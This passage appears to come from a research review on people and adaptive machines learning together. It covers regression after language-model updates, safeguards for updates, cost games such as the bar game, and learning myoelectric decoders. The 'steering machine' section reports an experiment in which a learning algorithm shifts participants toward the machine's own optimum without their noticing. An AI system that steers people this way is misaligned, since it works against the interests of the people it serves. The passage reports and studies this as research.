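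The next step is a validation gate, which blocks the update unless it meets standards that the developers set in advance. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend a separate standard for each kind of risk, since a good average can hide a serious failure. For a coding assistant, they suggest requiring that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, that all structured output have the right format, and that security tests find no violations. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, adds that developers should test every update on a permanent set of cases, to find what the update broke, and on a fresh set, to check whether it works under changed conditions.

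An update that passes can still be released in stages, first to a few users and then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This isn't possible for an AI teammate with only one user, but the teammate could try the new behaviour on low-stakes tasks first. If problems appear, the developers roll back to the saved previous version.

Rolling back an update can introduce new errors for the user. In the worked example, the new adviser was right on 90 cases, and the old one was right on only 70 of those. Rolling back would therefore break 20 correct answers, whereas the update broke 10. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that, for language models that judge search results, returning to the old version after a successful upgrade could break far more correct judgements than the upgrade had. A quick rollback does at least spare users from learning the new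 version and then having to unlearn it.

Moghaddam and Alipour found that studies of adaptive partners rarely specify such safeguards. They sketch how the safeguards might work for a robot that shares a factory aisle with workers. If a worker keeps waving it aside, the robot could learn to change its pacing. The new policy would first run in shadow, then pass a gate, then replace the old one all at once, and operators could withdraw it at any time. The reviewers consider withdrawal especially important when a policy controls whether a robot speaks to someone or occupies an aisle. The factory example is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether workers would find such a robot easier to predict.

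### Updates to language models

In research on language models, a negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is 100% minus the compatibility score. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in six pairs of small open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. The new models' average accuracy was 4 to 29 percentage points higher. But in each of the five pairs with comparable models, on a test of 164 coding problems, the new model failed 10 to 17 that the old one had solved, which is at least 8% of the old model's successes. Negative flips also occurred on simple factual questions, such as which animal is the loudest on Earth, where one model's answer changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey.

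Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would identify these cases in advance. The new model's own confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the two versions diverged helped more often with code and harder mathematics. They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three examples they highlight, and they had chosen the signals after seeing the results. Such a system could also be harder to predict, because users wouldn't know which version was answering.

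People who use a model over the internet may not know when it has been updated. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In their small trial with Claude models, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but the same prompt also gave varying results in repeated runs, so the difference could have been chance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it, and regularly running a few "canary" prompts whose answers would reveal a change in the model's character. The canary prompts would not measure the distress that some users feel when a familiar assistant changes.

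Newer methods try to prevent flips as well as detect them. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of upgrades to search components, describes earlier work that blends the old model's weights with the new one's to keep most of the improvement with fewer flips. The method in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) is stricter. The system learns when to withhold an answer but never gives a different one, so users may lose some correct answers, up to a limit that developers set, but don't get new wrong ones. As with CAJA's datasets, stability involves a trade-off. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that protecting what an image classifier has learned can make it worse at learning new categories.

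### When updates are small and continuous

Most of these safeguards assume separate updates, each with a version before and a version after, but an AI teammate that learns during a task may change every few minutes. Each change is usually smaller, so it should be less disruptive. The study of search judgements found that regression rates were severe after major overhauls and gradually declined as developers moved to refinements.

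Small losses can still add up. Suppose a system updates every night and each version keeps 99% of the previous version's correct answers. If lost answers never come back, only about 74% of the original correct answers remain after 30 nights. Every update might pass a check against the previous night's version, so developers should also compare it with the version that the user last had time to learn.

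Users may find many small changes harder to notice than one large one. If last night's update broke one trusted answer in a hundred, someone who handles 20 cases today has only an 18% chance of seeing a newly broken answer. They may go on trusting the system for days while the errors accumulate. Developers have a similar problem because a 1% change in a test of 200 cases is two cases, and a language model's answers can vary that much between runs.

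For frequent updates, *RADE* proposes tracking the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different type of action, such as answering, declining or asking a human. Unlike compatibility, this measure also counts improvements, which can surprise users too. In the worked example, the new adviser got 10 answers wrong that had been right and corrected 20 others, so at least 30% of its recommendations changed. But a measure based only on the type of action would miss all of these changes, because the adviser gave an answer every time.

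A system could also collect data continuously but change its behaviour only at natural breaks, such as the end of a shift. That would leave time to test each update first, but the system could not respond to temporary conditions during the shift, such as a worker getting tired. If the system changes during the task, the user's reaction to one change becomes data for the next. A test on a fixed set of old cases cannot capture this, because the user changes along with the system.

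## Simple cost games in which person and machine both learn

When a person and a machine adjust to each other, a developer cannot tell how the pair will behave by testing either of them alone. An invented calculation shows why. Suppose two partners are lining up a part with a target, and e is their shared error, the distance still to go. In each round both see the error and correct it at the same moment, the person by a fraction a and the machine by a fraction b. What remains is

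*new e = (1 − a − b) × e*

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the factor is 0.1, so an error of 10 cm shrinks to 1 cm and then to 1 mm, and the pair settles. If the machine corrects too strongly, with b = 1.5, the factor is −1.1 and the error grows from 10 cm to 11, 12.1 and 13.3 cm, on alternate sides of the target. Either would settle without the other, because the person alone would multiply the error by 0.4 each round and the machine alone by −0.5, overshooting the target by less each time.

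The pair settles only when a + b is between 0 and 2. A machine with b = 1.5 is therefore stable with a cautious partner who corrects less than half the error, but unstable with one who corrects more. The instability arises because each partner corrects as if the other were doing nothing, so taking turns would also solve the problem. If the person corrects first and the machine then corrects what is left, each round multiplies the error by 0.4 × −0.5, or −0.2.

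### Two learners with different goals

Partners may also have different goals. A worker might want a robot to hold a part high to spare the worker's back, while the robot's designers have set it to hold parts low to save power. Researchers describe each goal with a cost, a number that the learner tries to minimise.

Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, a doctoral thesis, analysed pairs that learn by gradient descent, which means that each learner keeps stepping in the direction that lowers its own cost fastest. Near a resting point, where neither has any reason to step further, the deviations in one round determine those in the next:

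*new deviations = (I − ΓJ) × old deviations*

Here I is the identity matrix, Γ holds the two adaptation rates, and J describes how the slope of each learner's cost changes when either learner moves. The pair returns to the resting point after a small disturbance if the spectral radius of I − ΓJ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. This is the same test as in the shared-error example, but with more than one number to track.

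The adaptation rates are part of the matrix, so changing one of them can determine whether the pair settles. In some of Chasnov's numerical examples, slowing one learner made a stable resting point unstable.

The partners may settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions at which neither could lower their own cost by changing only their own action. If each partner controls a single number and takes small enough steps, a stable Nash equilibrium stays stable whatever the ratio of their learning rates. This is not guaranteed when each controls several numbers.

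### The bar game

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested three learning algorithms on people. The experiments date from 2020, and a preprint with the same title, by Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), gives the details. Participants came from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, with 20 different people in each experiment. They saw a bar on the screen and had to keep it as small as possible by moving a cursor left or right. The cursor's position, from −1 to 1, was the person's action, h. The machine chose a number of its own, m, which participants could not see. The height of the bar showed the person's cost, which depended on both numbers:

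*person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125*

*machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm*

The researchers chose these formulas so that the two goals partly conflicted and each theory of how the game might end predicted a different pair of actions. The table gives the predicted actions and their resulting costs.

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
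|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one partner leads and the other makes the best reply to the leader's action. The leader chooses the action that gives the leader the best result, taking that reply into account. In this game the machine's best reply is to copy the person, so m = h. A person who leads therefore chooses 0.2, the best position for them when the machine copies it.

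### Slow and fast machines

In the first experiment the machine used gradient descent. Sixty times a second, it moved a fraction α of the way from its current action towards the person's:

*new m = (1 − α)m + αh*

Each participant played two 40-second trials at each of seven adaptation rates, which ranged from α = 0 to α = 1 and came in random order. At α = 0 the machine stayed fixed at its Nash action of −0.2. At α = 0.003 it closed about a sixth of the gap each second, and at α = 1 it copied the person at once.

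The formulas show why the rate should matter. Suppose both partners are at −0.2, where the person's cost is 0.144, and the person moves the cursor to −0.1. If the machine hardly reacts, the cost rises to 0.149 and the bar grows, so the person moves back. If the machine follows immediately, the cost falls to 0.116 and the person keeps going until 0.2, where the cost stops falling. People learn the effect of their own movement when the machine is slow, but the combined effect of their movement and the machine's reply when it is fast.

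People behaved much as this predicts. When the machine stayed still, their average action did not differ significantly from the Nash value (p = .20). When it copied them at once, their average action did not differ significantly from the Stackelberg value (p = .49). Between these extremes, their actions shifted from the Nash value towards the Stackelberg value as the machine adapted faster. By the cost formulas, the full shift cuts the person's cost by 44% and leaves the machine's unchanged.

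If people had also been doing gradient descent, the machine's adaptation rate could have affected how the game reached a resting point, and whether it reached one, but not where that point was. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift in a simulation by assuming that the person tries a small movement, waits while the machine takes many steps, and only then judges whether the bar has shrunk.

Faster adaptation appears to have made this machine easier to anticipate. Chasnov suggests that quick replies help people foresee what the machine will do, though nobody asked participants to predict its actions. The fast machine also had an advantage that many learning systems lack, because its policy was always to copy the cursor and only its action changed. A toolbar that always shows the latest commands also changes constantly by a fixed rule. A fast-learning decoder for a muscle-controlled cursor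 changes the rule itself, so faster learning could well make it harder to anticipate.

The study provides little evidence about workload and none about trust. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX only once, after all their trials, so their ratings cannot show whether a fast machine was less tiring than a slow one. Across all 120 people in the main experiments and in repeats with differently shaped costs, the median ratings on a scale converted to 0–100 were 25 for mental demand, 30 for frustration and 40 for effort.

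### A truthful display that can mislead

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the rate experiment with one- and two-dimensional actions and 30 people in each version. Participants now had to keep a circle small. When person and machine each controlled two numbers, people ended near the Nash equilibrium when the machine's adaptation rate α was 0.001, about halfway between the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. The slowest machine started away from both equilibria and was learning, unlike the machine that stayed still in the earlier study.

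Another 30 people played with a different display, a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor. Each dot showed the cost the person would incur at that spot, with lighter shades for lower costs. This display moved people's actions towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for them, even though such live information might be expected to help someone keep up with a changing partner.

The likely reason is that the map only showed which spots would be good if the machine kept its current action, and with a fast machine the shading changed as soon as people got there. Isa and colleagues suspect that people relied on the map when the machine was slow and paid more attention to the colour under the cursor when it was fast. A map that also accounted for the machine's response might have led people towards the Stackelberg equilibrium instead, but nobody tested one.

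The comparison is less certain because the software took 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the machine updated at those rates, then at α = 0.01 it closed 45% of the gap each second with the circle but only 21% with the map. The slower adaptation alone would push people towards the Nash equilibrium.

### A machine that models the person

In the bar game, Chasnov and colleagues gave the next group a machine that learned how people responded to it. Its policy was a straight line, m = Lh, where the slope L is how far the machine moves for each unit the person moves. L started at 1, so the machine at first copied the person.

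Trials came in pairs of 20 seconds each. The machine followed its line exactly in one trial and added a small constant in the other. It compared the person's typical action in the two trials to estimate how much the person moved when it moved. It then calculated its own best slope against such a person before the next pair began. In theory, people facing a machine that copies them will move 0.2 units in the opposite direction for each unit the machine shifts, which should lead the machine to raise its slope to 1.17. That changes how people respond, so the machine has to estimate again. After enough rounds the slope should level off at about 1.35, where each partner's expectations about the other are correct.

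After ten rounds the slopes had come close to this prediction, but the actions still fell significantly short of it. The machine did worse as a result. In theory its cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. Each update was the machine's best reply to the person it had just observed, but the person then changed too. A learner can therefore do worse by modelling its partner accurately if it ignores how the partner will react to its new policy.

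### A machine that steers the person

The last group played with a machine that did take this reaction into account, though without modelling the person. In each pair of trials, it tried two slightly different slopes, L and L + Δ, and recorded its own cost under each. It then changed the slope in whichever direction had lowered that cost. This is still gradient descent, but on the policy instead of the action.

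The slope matters because it changes what the person gains by moving. For a machine that plays m = Lh, the person's best action is

*h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)*

When L is 1, this gives the Stackelberg value of 0.2. When L is 5/11, it gives 0, where the machine's cost is lowest. At that slope, moving the cursor by 0.1 in either direction raises the person's cost from 0.096 to about 0.100, so it makes sense to stay. Other combinations would be much better for the person, but they can't reach them by moving the cursor alone, because the machine sets m.

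Over ten rounds, people's actions moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. By the end, neither their actions nor the machine's cost differed significantly from the values at that optimum. This is limited evidence that they reached it, because the test statistics in the preprint fit about nine participants better than the stated 20, and small samples often miss real differences. But the machine also reached its optimum with 20 other people when it started from a slope of 0, and with 18 more when the researchers moved the optimum to different places, so the steering does not seem to depend on a particular starting slope or optimum.

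Whether people lost out depends on the comparison. Their predicted cost under steering is 20% higher than with a machine that copies them, but a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium, where they would be with a machine that never moves from −0.2. The finding is worrying mainly because the machine steered people without ever learning what they wanted. The person responded correctly to everything on the screen but could not see that another policy would have been better.

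### Reaching the person's optimum

A similar method can work in the person's favour. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, gave the machine no cost of its own. The machine had to find the pair of actions that the person liked best, without seeing the person's cost or trying to reconstruct it. The usual approach infers the cost from the person's behaviour, but this can be difficult to compute, and several different costs may explain the same behaviour.

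The machine keeps a guess at the best pair of actions and improves it with two trials per round. The person's cost in this experiment was ½h² + ½m², where h is the person's action and m is the machine's, so the best pair was 0 and 0. For example, the machine might start with a guess of 0.2 for the person and 0.6 for itself.

1. In one trial the machine holds still at 0.6. The person settles at 0, and this becomes the new guess for the person.
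2. In the other trial the machine moves with the person, starting from the old guess, so that m = h + 0.4. The person would like both numbers to be 0 but can't have that, and compromises at h = −0.2, which brings m down to 0.2. This becomes the machine's new guess for itself.
3. In later rounds the machine's guess for itself halves each time, to 0.1, then 0.05 and so on.

The second trial works because the person has some control over the machine's action and uses it to move that action towards what they prefer. The machine can infer this preference from the result without information about the reason for it.

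Isa and colleagues tested the simplest version on 80 people, with ten people for each of eight starting guesses. They tested each version with more dimensions on 20 people. In every version, the guesses converged on the person's optimum within ten rounds and closely matched simulations.

This test was easy, however, because the experimenters supplied the cost and so knew what participants were trying to achieve. With this formula, the person's best position is also the same whatever fixed position the machine takes. Isa and colleagues report that pilot experiments with the more complex costs of the earlier games also converged, but give no figures. The method also slows down as the number of controls grows. When each side controlled two numbers, each round took five trials of 25 seconds, one for the current policy and one for each of the four slopes that the machine could vary. If the pattern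 holds, ten numbers on each side would take 101 trials, or about 42 minutes, per round.

By contrast, *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) describes a robot that estimates the person's cost while helping them move their wrist. In an experiment with 20 people, the estimates for a typical participant stabilised after about 20 seconds, before Isa and colleagues' machine would have finished its first round of 25-second trials. However, the accuracy of such estimates is limited by how well the designers' assumed formula describes the person's cost.

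Both the steering machine and the one that finds the person's optimum change their policy only between trials, so people have time within each trial to find their best response to it. What the machine learns from that response can benefit either partner, depending on whose cost the algorithm reduces. Someone watching the cursor would have trouble telling the two machines apart.

### Settling in a bad place

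Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that a pair can stop changing without having learned to work together. When a single learner settles, it has found at least a local optimum, but two learners can settle where neither is doing as well as it could, or keep adapting to each other in a cycle and never settle.

In the bar game, if the person played 0.1 and the machine 0.2, their costs would be 0.058 and 0.010. Both costs would be lower than at the Nash equilibrium, at the Stackelberg equilibrium or when each correctly anticipates the other. But the two would not stay there, because the machine could lower its cost slightly by moving to 0.1, and the person would then respond. Each move would lower the cost of the partner who makes it, but together the moves would lead away from a result that both would prefer.

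The same happens between people. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into physical tasks. Pairs of people mostly ended at Nash equilibria, but individuals who played both roles, using both hands, found the cooperative solution. People were therefore able to make the cooperative movements, so the pairs' results came from having two decision-makers, each trying to limit their own effort.

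A pair can even settle where one partner has the worst action available. An example in Chasnov's thesis leads to the following cost for the person, where x is the person's action and y the machine's:

*person's cost = −0.2x² + xy − 0.5y²*

The machine's cost is the exact opposite. When both actions are 0, the person could lower their cost by moving in either direction if the machine stayed still. But if x drifts upwards, the machine raises y, which reverses the slope the person is following and brings them back to 0. The point is stable if the machine's adaptation rate is more than 0.4 times the person's, and unstable below that. This assumes the person only follows the local slope. A real person might notice that they keep being pushed back and try a larger move.

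In any of these places the person may be able to predict the machine perfectly. The steering machine at its final slope follows one simple rule, but a participant who had worked it out could not have found a better place to put the cursor. A machine can therefore be highly predictable and still fit the person poorly, and a developer who checks only that its behaviour has become steady will miss the poor fit.

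### What the cursor leaves out

These games allow exact predictions because they leave out most of what people do in teams. The experimenters mirrored the controls at random between trials so nobody could memorise the best position. This also kept participants from building the kind of long-standing mental model that an update can break. The games show only how people adapt over seconds to a partner they have no expectations about.

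Participants also couldn't usefully plan ahead. With a longer view, someone could have beaten the steering machine by keeping the cursor at 0.2 whatever the bar did. The machine's own cost would then have been lowest at a slope of 1, and the person would have ended with a cost of 0.080 instead of 0.096. Some people may try to teach a learning partner in this way when they get the chance. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* (2013) describes an experiment with the Stag Hunt, a game in which a player can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch the more valuable stag. People took longer over each move with a partner that learned than with partners that followed fixed strategies. The researchers thought players might have been trying to guide the learner towards stags. If so, players spent part of the extra time trying to improve later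 play, and a study that counted it only as a burden would overlook that purpose.

Language might change the outcome more than any adaptation rate. Two partners who could talk might agree on 0.1 and 0.2, though each would have to trust the other not to drift. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people exchanged two rounds of messages with a partner before deciding whether to cooperate. They knew whether the partner was a person or a language model. They cooperated with models designed to act fairly about as often as with other people, but less often with models that were selfish or almost always cooperated. A partner's steady generosity was not enough to win people's cooperation, which would be hard to explain with a formula based only on the current pair of actions.

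Even that experiment gave people a new partner in every round, so no partner could earn a reputation. Someone who works with the same AI teammate every day can remember that it took advantage of them last week, and may refuse to follow it even when following would benefit them. They may also tolerate a clumsy week from a teammate that has improved before. In the bar game, a participant's cost at any moment depends only on the two partners' positions, so grudges and patience cannot affect it.

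## A muscle-controlled cursor with a fast or slow learning decoder

In the bar game, the cursor went wherever the person moved it, and the fastest-adapting machine always followed the same rule. People who control a cursor with their muscles have neither advantage. They first have to learn which contractions move the cursor in which direction, and this mapping keeps changing if the machine keeps learning.

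In a myoelectric interface, electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical activity of muscles, and software called a decoder turns it into commands for a cursor or a prosthetic hand. A decoder that works for one person may work badly for another, because arms differ, electrodes sit in slightly different places and people choose different gestures. Engineers therefore often let the decoder keep learning during use.

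Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues compared fast-learning and slow-learning decoders in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Madduri's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024), gives a fuller account of the same experiment.

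### From forearm to cursor

Fourteen volunteers, with an average age of 23 and no known motor disorders, each wore a patch of 64 electrodes on the forearm. A red target wandered unpredictably around a screen for five minutes, and they had to keep a blue cursor as close to it as possible. Some used the wrist like a joystick, while others opened and closed a fist, pointed with a finger or thumb, or waved the whole hand. The system worked as a loop:

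1. Sixty times a second, the software converted the muscle activity into 64 numbers, one for each electrode.
2. The decoder multiplied these numbers by its weights (two for each electrode) and added up the results to get the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed.
3. The person saw the cursor move and adjusted their contractions.
4. About every 20 seconds, the software refitted the decoder to the most recent data. The programmed interval was 20 seconds, but in practice it was closer to 18.

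To refit the decoder, the software needs to know where the person was trying to go. It assumed that they always wanted to move straight to the target. It then looked for the weights that minimised this cost over the last 20 seconds:

*decoder's cost = squared error in cursor velocity + λ × squared size of the weights*

The second term is a penalty on what Madduri calls the decoder's "effort". A decoder with large weights moves the cursor a long way in response to a slight contraction, and a higher λ discourages this. The software did not switch to the best-fitting weights at once, but blended them with the old ones:

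*new decoder = (1 − s) × old decoder + s × best-fitting decoder*

The adaptation rate, s, was 0.25 for the slow decoder and 0.75 for the fast one. The researchers also used two penalties, one ten times the other, and two starting points, with random weights that were either all positive or all negative. Combining these settings gave eight versions of the decoder. Each participant used every version for five minutes in random order, took a break, and then used all eight again. The decoder went back to its random weights at the start of each trial, so the cursor was barely controllable at first.

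### Slower learning, better tracking

Participants tracked the target much better in the last 30 seconds of a trial than in the first 30. Their error fell significantly more with the slow decoder than with the fast one (p = .0001). Neither the penalty (p = .33) nor the starting point (p = .67) had a significant effect on this improvement.

Only the fastest learning rate harmed control. In pilot tests, the researchers also tried an intermediate rate of 0.5, and its results did not differ significantly from those at 0.25.

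The fast decoder's one advantage was that it got rid of its useless random weights sooner. After two refits, or about 36 seconds, they made up only 6% of the decoder. The slow decoder took eight refits, or almost two and a half minutes, to reduce them to 10%, but it still came out ahead within five minutes.

Madduri suspects that slow adaptation is less sensitive to random fluctuations in muscle activity and to changes in how hard people try. For a rough calculation, suppose the person's behaviour is constant and each best-fitting decoder differs from the ideal one by an independent random error. In the long run, the slow decoder's typical error is about 38% of the error in a single refit, compared with 77% for the fast decoder. The fast decoder also changes about three and a half times as much from one refit to the next, so the person has to cope with much larger changes even though their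 own behaviour hasn't changed.

The best rate probably depends on the user and the device. Many successful decoders for electrodes implanted in the brain adapt rapidly, and Madduri suggests that their more experienced users may learn at a different speed from the beginners in this study. The study's evidence about predictability is indirect, because it measured tracking and muscle activity but not workload, trust or how well people could predict the cursor's movement. People controlled the cursor less well when its response to their muscles changed faster, which is consistent with their having trouble anticipating it.

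### Whether people learned less

The decoder's weights are recorded, but researchers have to infer the person's strategy from what the person does. For every 20 seconds of each trial, Madduri estimated an "encoder", a set of linear formulas that predict the activity at each electrode from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors. Running the predicted muscle activity through the decoder reproduced the cursor's position and velocity fairly well (average R² of 0.72 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect).

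People's encoders changed less during a trial with the fast decoder than with the slow one (p < .001). Madduri interprets this to mean that the fast decoder changed too quickly for people to match it. The slow decoder and its user also came closer to an ideal combination, in which the encoder undoes what the decoder does and the cursor follows the target exactly. If so, fast adaptation interfered with people's learning as well as their tracking.

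Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a reply to the published study, that the experiment cannot separate a change in the person from a change in the whole system. An encoder summarises how someone responded to the situations that arose in those 20 seconds, and the decoder affects which situations arise.

For example, suppose someone contracts harder as the error grows, but only up to a limit. A straight line fitted to their responses will be steeper when most errors are small than when many exceed the limit. If their tracking improves during the trial, their encoder will seem to change even though they still respond to each size of error in the same way. Tracking improved more with the slow decoder, so this effect alone could make people seem to have learned more with it.

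Waggoner also proves that, conversely, a person's responses can vary without changing the estimated encoder, if the variations cancel out within each 20-second period. Such exact cancellation seems unlikely in practice. The effect of changing situations is a more serious problem, because real muscles have limits.

There is better evidence that people learned something, since their errors were lower in the second block of trials than in the first, both midway through a trial and at the end, even though the decoder restarted each time. But this comparison pools the fast and slow decoders. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to see how people respond, or running longer trials without restarting it. Another option is to give everyone the same fixed decoder after each trial and see how well they control it. Until someone does this, saying that people's measured muscle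 strategy changed less with the fast decoder is safer than saying that they learned less.

### What the game model predicted

Madduri and colleagues chose the three settings because a mathematical model suggested that each would matter. The model treats the person and the decoder as two players who each reduce their own cost function, as in the bar game. In the university news article *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Gillam (2026) quotes Amy Orsborn, one of the senior researchers, as saying that the design of such interfaces used to be "always ad hoc".

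In the simplest version, there is one electrode and the target is at 1. The person produces a signal of strength E, and the decoder multiplies it by D, so the cursor goes to D × E. If both have the same effort penalty λ, their costs are

*person's cost = (1 − DE)² + λE²*

*decoder's cost = (1 − DE)² + λD²*

If λ is between 0 and 1, the pair can settle where E and D are both √(1 − λ) or both −√(1 − λ). When λ is 0.5, these values are about 0.71 and −0.71, and the cursor gets only halfway to the target because each player is saving effort.

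The model predicts that the starting point may influence which of the two solutions the pair reaches. It also predicts that the adaptation rates affect whether the pair settles at all, and that the decoder's penalty affects how the pair shares the effort, because a person whose decoder has smaller weights must produce a stronger signal.

As predicted, people produced larger muscle signals when a higher penalty gave the decoder smaller weights (p < .05). They did not fully compensate, so the cursor moved more slowly. With the more responsive decoder, some people relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some kept up their effort and moved it faster, and others did a bit of both. Madduri identified these groups by eye, but they suggest that the best decoder setting depends on what a person prefers as well as on how well they track.

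The lack of effect on tracking is less informative, because the researchers used pilot tests to choose two penalties that would not affect it. The starting point also had no significant effect on tracking, and only a subtle effect on the final combinations of encoder and decoder.

The model predicted that the adaptation rate would matter, but its simplest version does not explain why 0.75 was too fast. When λ is 0.5, the pair settles after a small disturbance as long as each player's step size is between 0 and 1, and it settles fastest at 0.5. Near the solution, the experiment's blending rule is equivalent to a step size of s/2, which is 0.125 for the slow decoder and 0.375 for the fast one. Both should therefore settle, and the fast decoder should settle sooner.

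With other penalties, the limit on each player's step size depends on the other's step size. If λ is 0.1, for instance, the decoder's step size must stay below about 0.86 when the person's is 0.2, and below about 0.61 when the person's is 0.5. The fast decoder would still be below both limits. The model could explain the fast decoder's failure if people learned very quickly, but nobody knew the participants' learning rates. Noise in the muscle signals, which this version of the model leaves out, seems a likelier explanation.

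### Should the decoder learn at all?

A slow-learning decoder beat a fast one, so a decoder that never changes might do better still. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove that, under their assumptions, a decoder that adapts along with the user cannot outperform the best fixed decoder if the user learns to use the fixed one optimally.

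The proof treats co-adaptation as a search through combinations of an encoder and a decoder. Each combination produces some average error, and at least one has the lowest. When the person and the decoder take turns adapting, they move from one combination to another, but they can't get the average error below that minimum. A designer who can calculate the best combination in advance can build its decoder and leave the person to learn the matching encoder.

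If the user and decoder take turns adapting, they can also settle on a combination of gesture and decoder that is not the best one available. The table gives the average tracking error for two decoders and two gestures in an invented example.

| | Usual gesture | New gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder A | 6 cm | 9 cm |
| Decoder B | 8 cm | 4 cm |

Suppose the pair starts with decoder B and the usual gesture, and the error is 8 cm. If B stays fixed, the person can reduce the error to 4 cm by learning the new gesture. But if the decoder adapts first, it turns into A and the error falls to 6 cm. The new gesture would then increase the error, so the person has no reason to give up the usual one. Something similar might have happened with Madduri's fast decoder, though the experiment did not test this.

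Merel and colleagues calculated the best combination for a common type of decoder, assuming that neural activity depends linearly on the intended movement and that the designer knows how noisy that activity is. They also assumed that users want to minimise the same squared error as the designer and can't change the pattern of their neural activity too much. They tested the result on people using simulated neural signals, so that they could set the noise themselves. The participants learned to use the fixed decoder and performed better with it, as predicted.

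De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In the simulations, a user gradually comes to repeat movements that they make often and that earn rewards, while the interface adapts to the pattern of the user's movements. This combination did better than when only the user learned and the interface stayed fixed. The users were simulated too, so the result depends on whether real people learn this way.

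The two results are compatible because De Santis compared co-adaptation with a fixed interface, while Merel and colleagues compared it with the best possible one. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) likewise shows that co-adaptation can outperform learning with a fixed decoder under mild assumptions. The practical disagreement is about three conditions that a fixed decoder needs to outperform a co-adaptive one.

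The designer has to know the best decoder in advance, and this is hardest to do for the people who most need one. Researchers usually fit a decoder by recording signals while someone moves their arm, but people with paralysis or an amputation can't do this. *Dynamic Analysis of Naive Adaptive Brain-Machine Interfaces* points out that the signals from imagined movements are weaker than those from actual movements and partly unrelated to them. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know what a user is trying to achieve or can learn, and that this also makes adaptive decoders hard to tune.

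The signals also have to stay much the same, but sweat, fatigue and shifting electrodes can change them, and an implant may pick up different neurons from one day to the next. In *Online Unsupervised Adaptation of Latent Representation for Myoelectric Control During User-Decoder Co-Adaptation*, researchers shifted the electrodes that controlled a prosthetic hand. Once the decoder had adapted, people could move cups roughly as quickly as before the shift.

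However, people can compensate for some changes themselves. Hahne, Markovic and Farina (2017), in *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces*, disturbed the muscle signals of ten able-bodied people and one amputee. They compared a decoder that chose between separate commands with one that responded continuously. The disturbance harmed both decoders about equally in recorded data, but it harmed the continuous one less in live use, probably because people could see the error building up and correct it.

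Finally, the person has to be able to learn the matching encoder. In one study that Madduri cites, 22% of 168 beginners failed to gain efficient control of an interface that read brain activity through the scalp. The interface was already adaptive, so letting the decoder learn does not remove this limit. In the invented example, someone who physically can't make the new gesture is better off with a decoder that adapts to their usual gesture.

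Lasting learning can occur even with an adaptive decoder. Madduri describes earlier work in which monkeys practised with a fixed decoder and formed a stable pattern of neural activity that they could recall quickly each day. In *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, Orsborn and colleagues (2014) found that such patterns could still form when the decoder adapted. The resulting skill also resisted interference when the context changed. The amount of decoder adaptation influenced how much the neural activity changed, so the animals were learning alongside the decoder.

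### Ways to keep a learning decoder steady

Madduri's blending rule comes from SmoothBatch, a method that Orsborn and colleagues developed for brain interfaces. Refitting the decoder in batches leaves it unchanged for about 20 seconds at a time, so a person can try a contraction several times and get a consistent response. Blending then limits how much the decoder can change at the end of each batch. Longer batches would give the person more time and the software more data, but would leave a bad decoder in place for longer.

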